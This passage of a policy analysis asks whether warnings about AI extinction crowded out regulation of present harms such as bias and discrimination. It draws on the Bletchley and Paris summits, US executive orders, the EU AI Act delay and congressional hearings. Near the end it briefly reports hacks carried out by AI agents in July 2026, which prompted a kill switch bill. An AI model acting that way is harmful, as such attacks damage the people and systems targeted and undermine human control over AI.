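In 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a plan that was closer to Omaar's position and did not adopt Bourgon's global coalition. The plan, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), called for an analysis of how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be, and for a policy framework based on the results.

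### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain in 2023 is the best case for the crowding-out claim. Hogarth's taskforce had an initial £100 million. In February 2024, ministers announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which deal with most of the harms AI already causes, prepare for AI. The comparison is rough because the larger sum was also meant to build up British AI and the regulators have their own budgets. It still suggests that ministers were more interested in catastrophic risks than in existing harms, but it does not show that the regulators would have received more without the taskforce.

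The Bletchley summit's agenda is clearer evidence, because a summit has a fixed number of sessions. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control. The fourth covered dangers to society, including threats to democracy and unfair treatment. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, and that other international and national processes were better suited to address those problems. That division is reasonable if those processes are working, but the two-day summit still spent time on existential risk that it could have spent on present harms.

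*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 helps test whether existential risk had been displacing present harms, because those harms should then have gained priority when governments stopped talking about it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk in Paris, and supports the shift because resources are limited and other AI harms are more urgent. It also argued that there was plenty of time, since AI agents were nowhere near doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. That argument no longer holds, because AI now does a growing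 share of the leading labs' research.

The final statement of the Paris AI summit gave more attention to present harms, covering inclusion, work and the environment, but Britain and the United States declined to sign it. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment. Vice President Vance set AI safety aside there, but he did not call for stronger rules on discrimination in its place. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit.

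The pattern in Washington was similar. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as weapons, so it addressed present harms even while extinction was in the news. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he removed both kinds of protection. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, the Trump administration also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected. It would have stopped states from regulating both biased algorithms and catastrophic risks. Congress did pass one notable law on a present harm, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The September 2026 accord asked companies for voluntary audits but created no new legal protection against either kind of harm.

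In the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, one kind of protection rises as the other falls. In the United States, both rose in 2023 and fell in 2025, which suggests that both depend on how willing a government is to regulate AI at all. A smaller trade-off could still occur at a given level of willingness, and Britain's choice to drop bias but keep loss of control looks like one.

### The EU's postponed duties

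The European Union has postponed most of its AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems but kept those already in force for the most capable general-purpose models, the outcome that critics feared. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with informing the Act. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

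If hiring software wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person will lack the protections due under the original timetable, while companies with the most powerful models must already assess the risk of losing control of those models. This is the strongest example of a government putting the more speculative risk first in practice, whatever its reasons.

Concern about extinction probably had little to do with the delay. When the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The high-risk duties also affect many businesses across the economy, while the systemic-risk duties affect a handful of very large developers, most of them American. Postponing a duty that has not begun is also easier than suspending one that companies already follow. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026,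 which suggests that legislators still cared about present harms.

Extinction warnings could still have contributed indirectly. A politician who can point to strict rules for the most powerful models may find it easier to relax other rules without seeming careless. Records of the negotiations might show whether anyone made that argument. The timing alone doesn't show it, because the delay came after governments had turned away from existential risk in Paris, not while they were most worried about it.

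### Security, China, lobbying and incidents

Competition with China explains much of American policy better than claims about extinction do, and concern about it predates the extinction statement. Roll Call notes that Senator Ted Cruz described AI as a race with China as early as 2016. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes three House hearings on AI held within three months. They dealt with competition with China, state and federal regulation, and the government's own use of AI, and none was about extinction.

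Warnings about existential risk and talk of an arms race can also reinforce each other. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time and our own creation". A listener who accepts that superintelligence is coming may decide to slow down, or may decide that America has to build it first. People who decide the latter have less patience for rules of any kind, including those on discrimination. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have used both the arms race and existential risk to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that this speeds up military use of AI while lowering safety standards. If this is right, extinction warnings can make a present danger worse even when officials spend as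 much time on it as before. The argument is plausible, but showing how often this happens would require comparing actual military decisions.

Hung and colleagues found that 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, compared with 170 for health care and 93 for finance, though experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Existing financial law may already cover some of those risks. Officials also describe AI risk in terms of security. In Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair speaks of threats to critical infrastructure and the spread of Chinese models into American software. A hearing on these threats can draw attention away from discrimination as much as one on superintelligence can.

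Lobbying is harder to separate from the other causes, because companies took different sides. Leach found that the participants in the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry, and that the state reports as a group discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. Some executives signed the extinction statement, but Nick Clegg of Meta warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. An industry that wants lighter rules can use either argument, so its influence probably did more to weaken protection in general than to put one risk ahead of another.

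Real incidents, above all the hacks by AI agents in July 2026, explain much of the most recent shift, including the urgency behind the kill switch bill. Those hacks were a harm that AI had already caused, which blurs the distinction between existing and possible future harms that the crowding-out claim depends on. Lawmakers often discuss both kinds of harm together. At a House roundtable that Newsday reported in April 2026, members raised existential fears, sensitive government data in chatbots and AI-generated pornography.

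The claim that attention to AI catastrophe crowds out present harms has some support where governments had fixed time or a fixed remit, as at the Bletchley summit and in Britain's AI Safety Institute. There is little evidence that extinction warnings caused any government to drop or delay a law on present harms, and other causes better explain the delays and repeals that did happen. The claim that these warnings diverted money is the least tested, because no government has published accounts that sort its AI spending by risk.

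Congress gave extinction more attention in September 2026 than ever before, which could change this. Democrats in the new Congress will have to choose between hearings on superintelligence and hearings on the electricity bills, lost jobs and children's chatbots that candidates campaigned on. Researchers could count both kinds of hearing from January 2027 and compare the totals with those for 2025 and early 2026. If hearings on present harms fall while the total number of AI hearings rises, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now.
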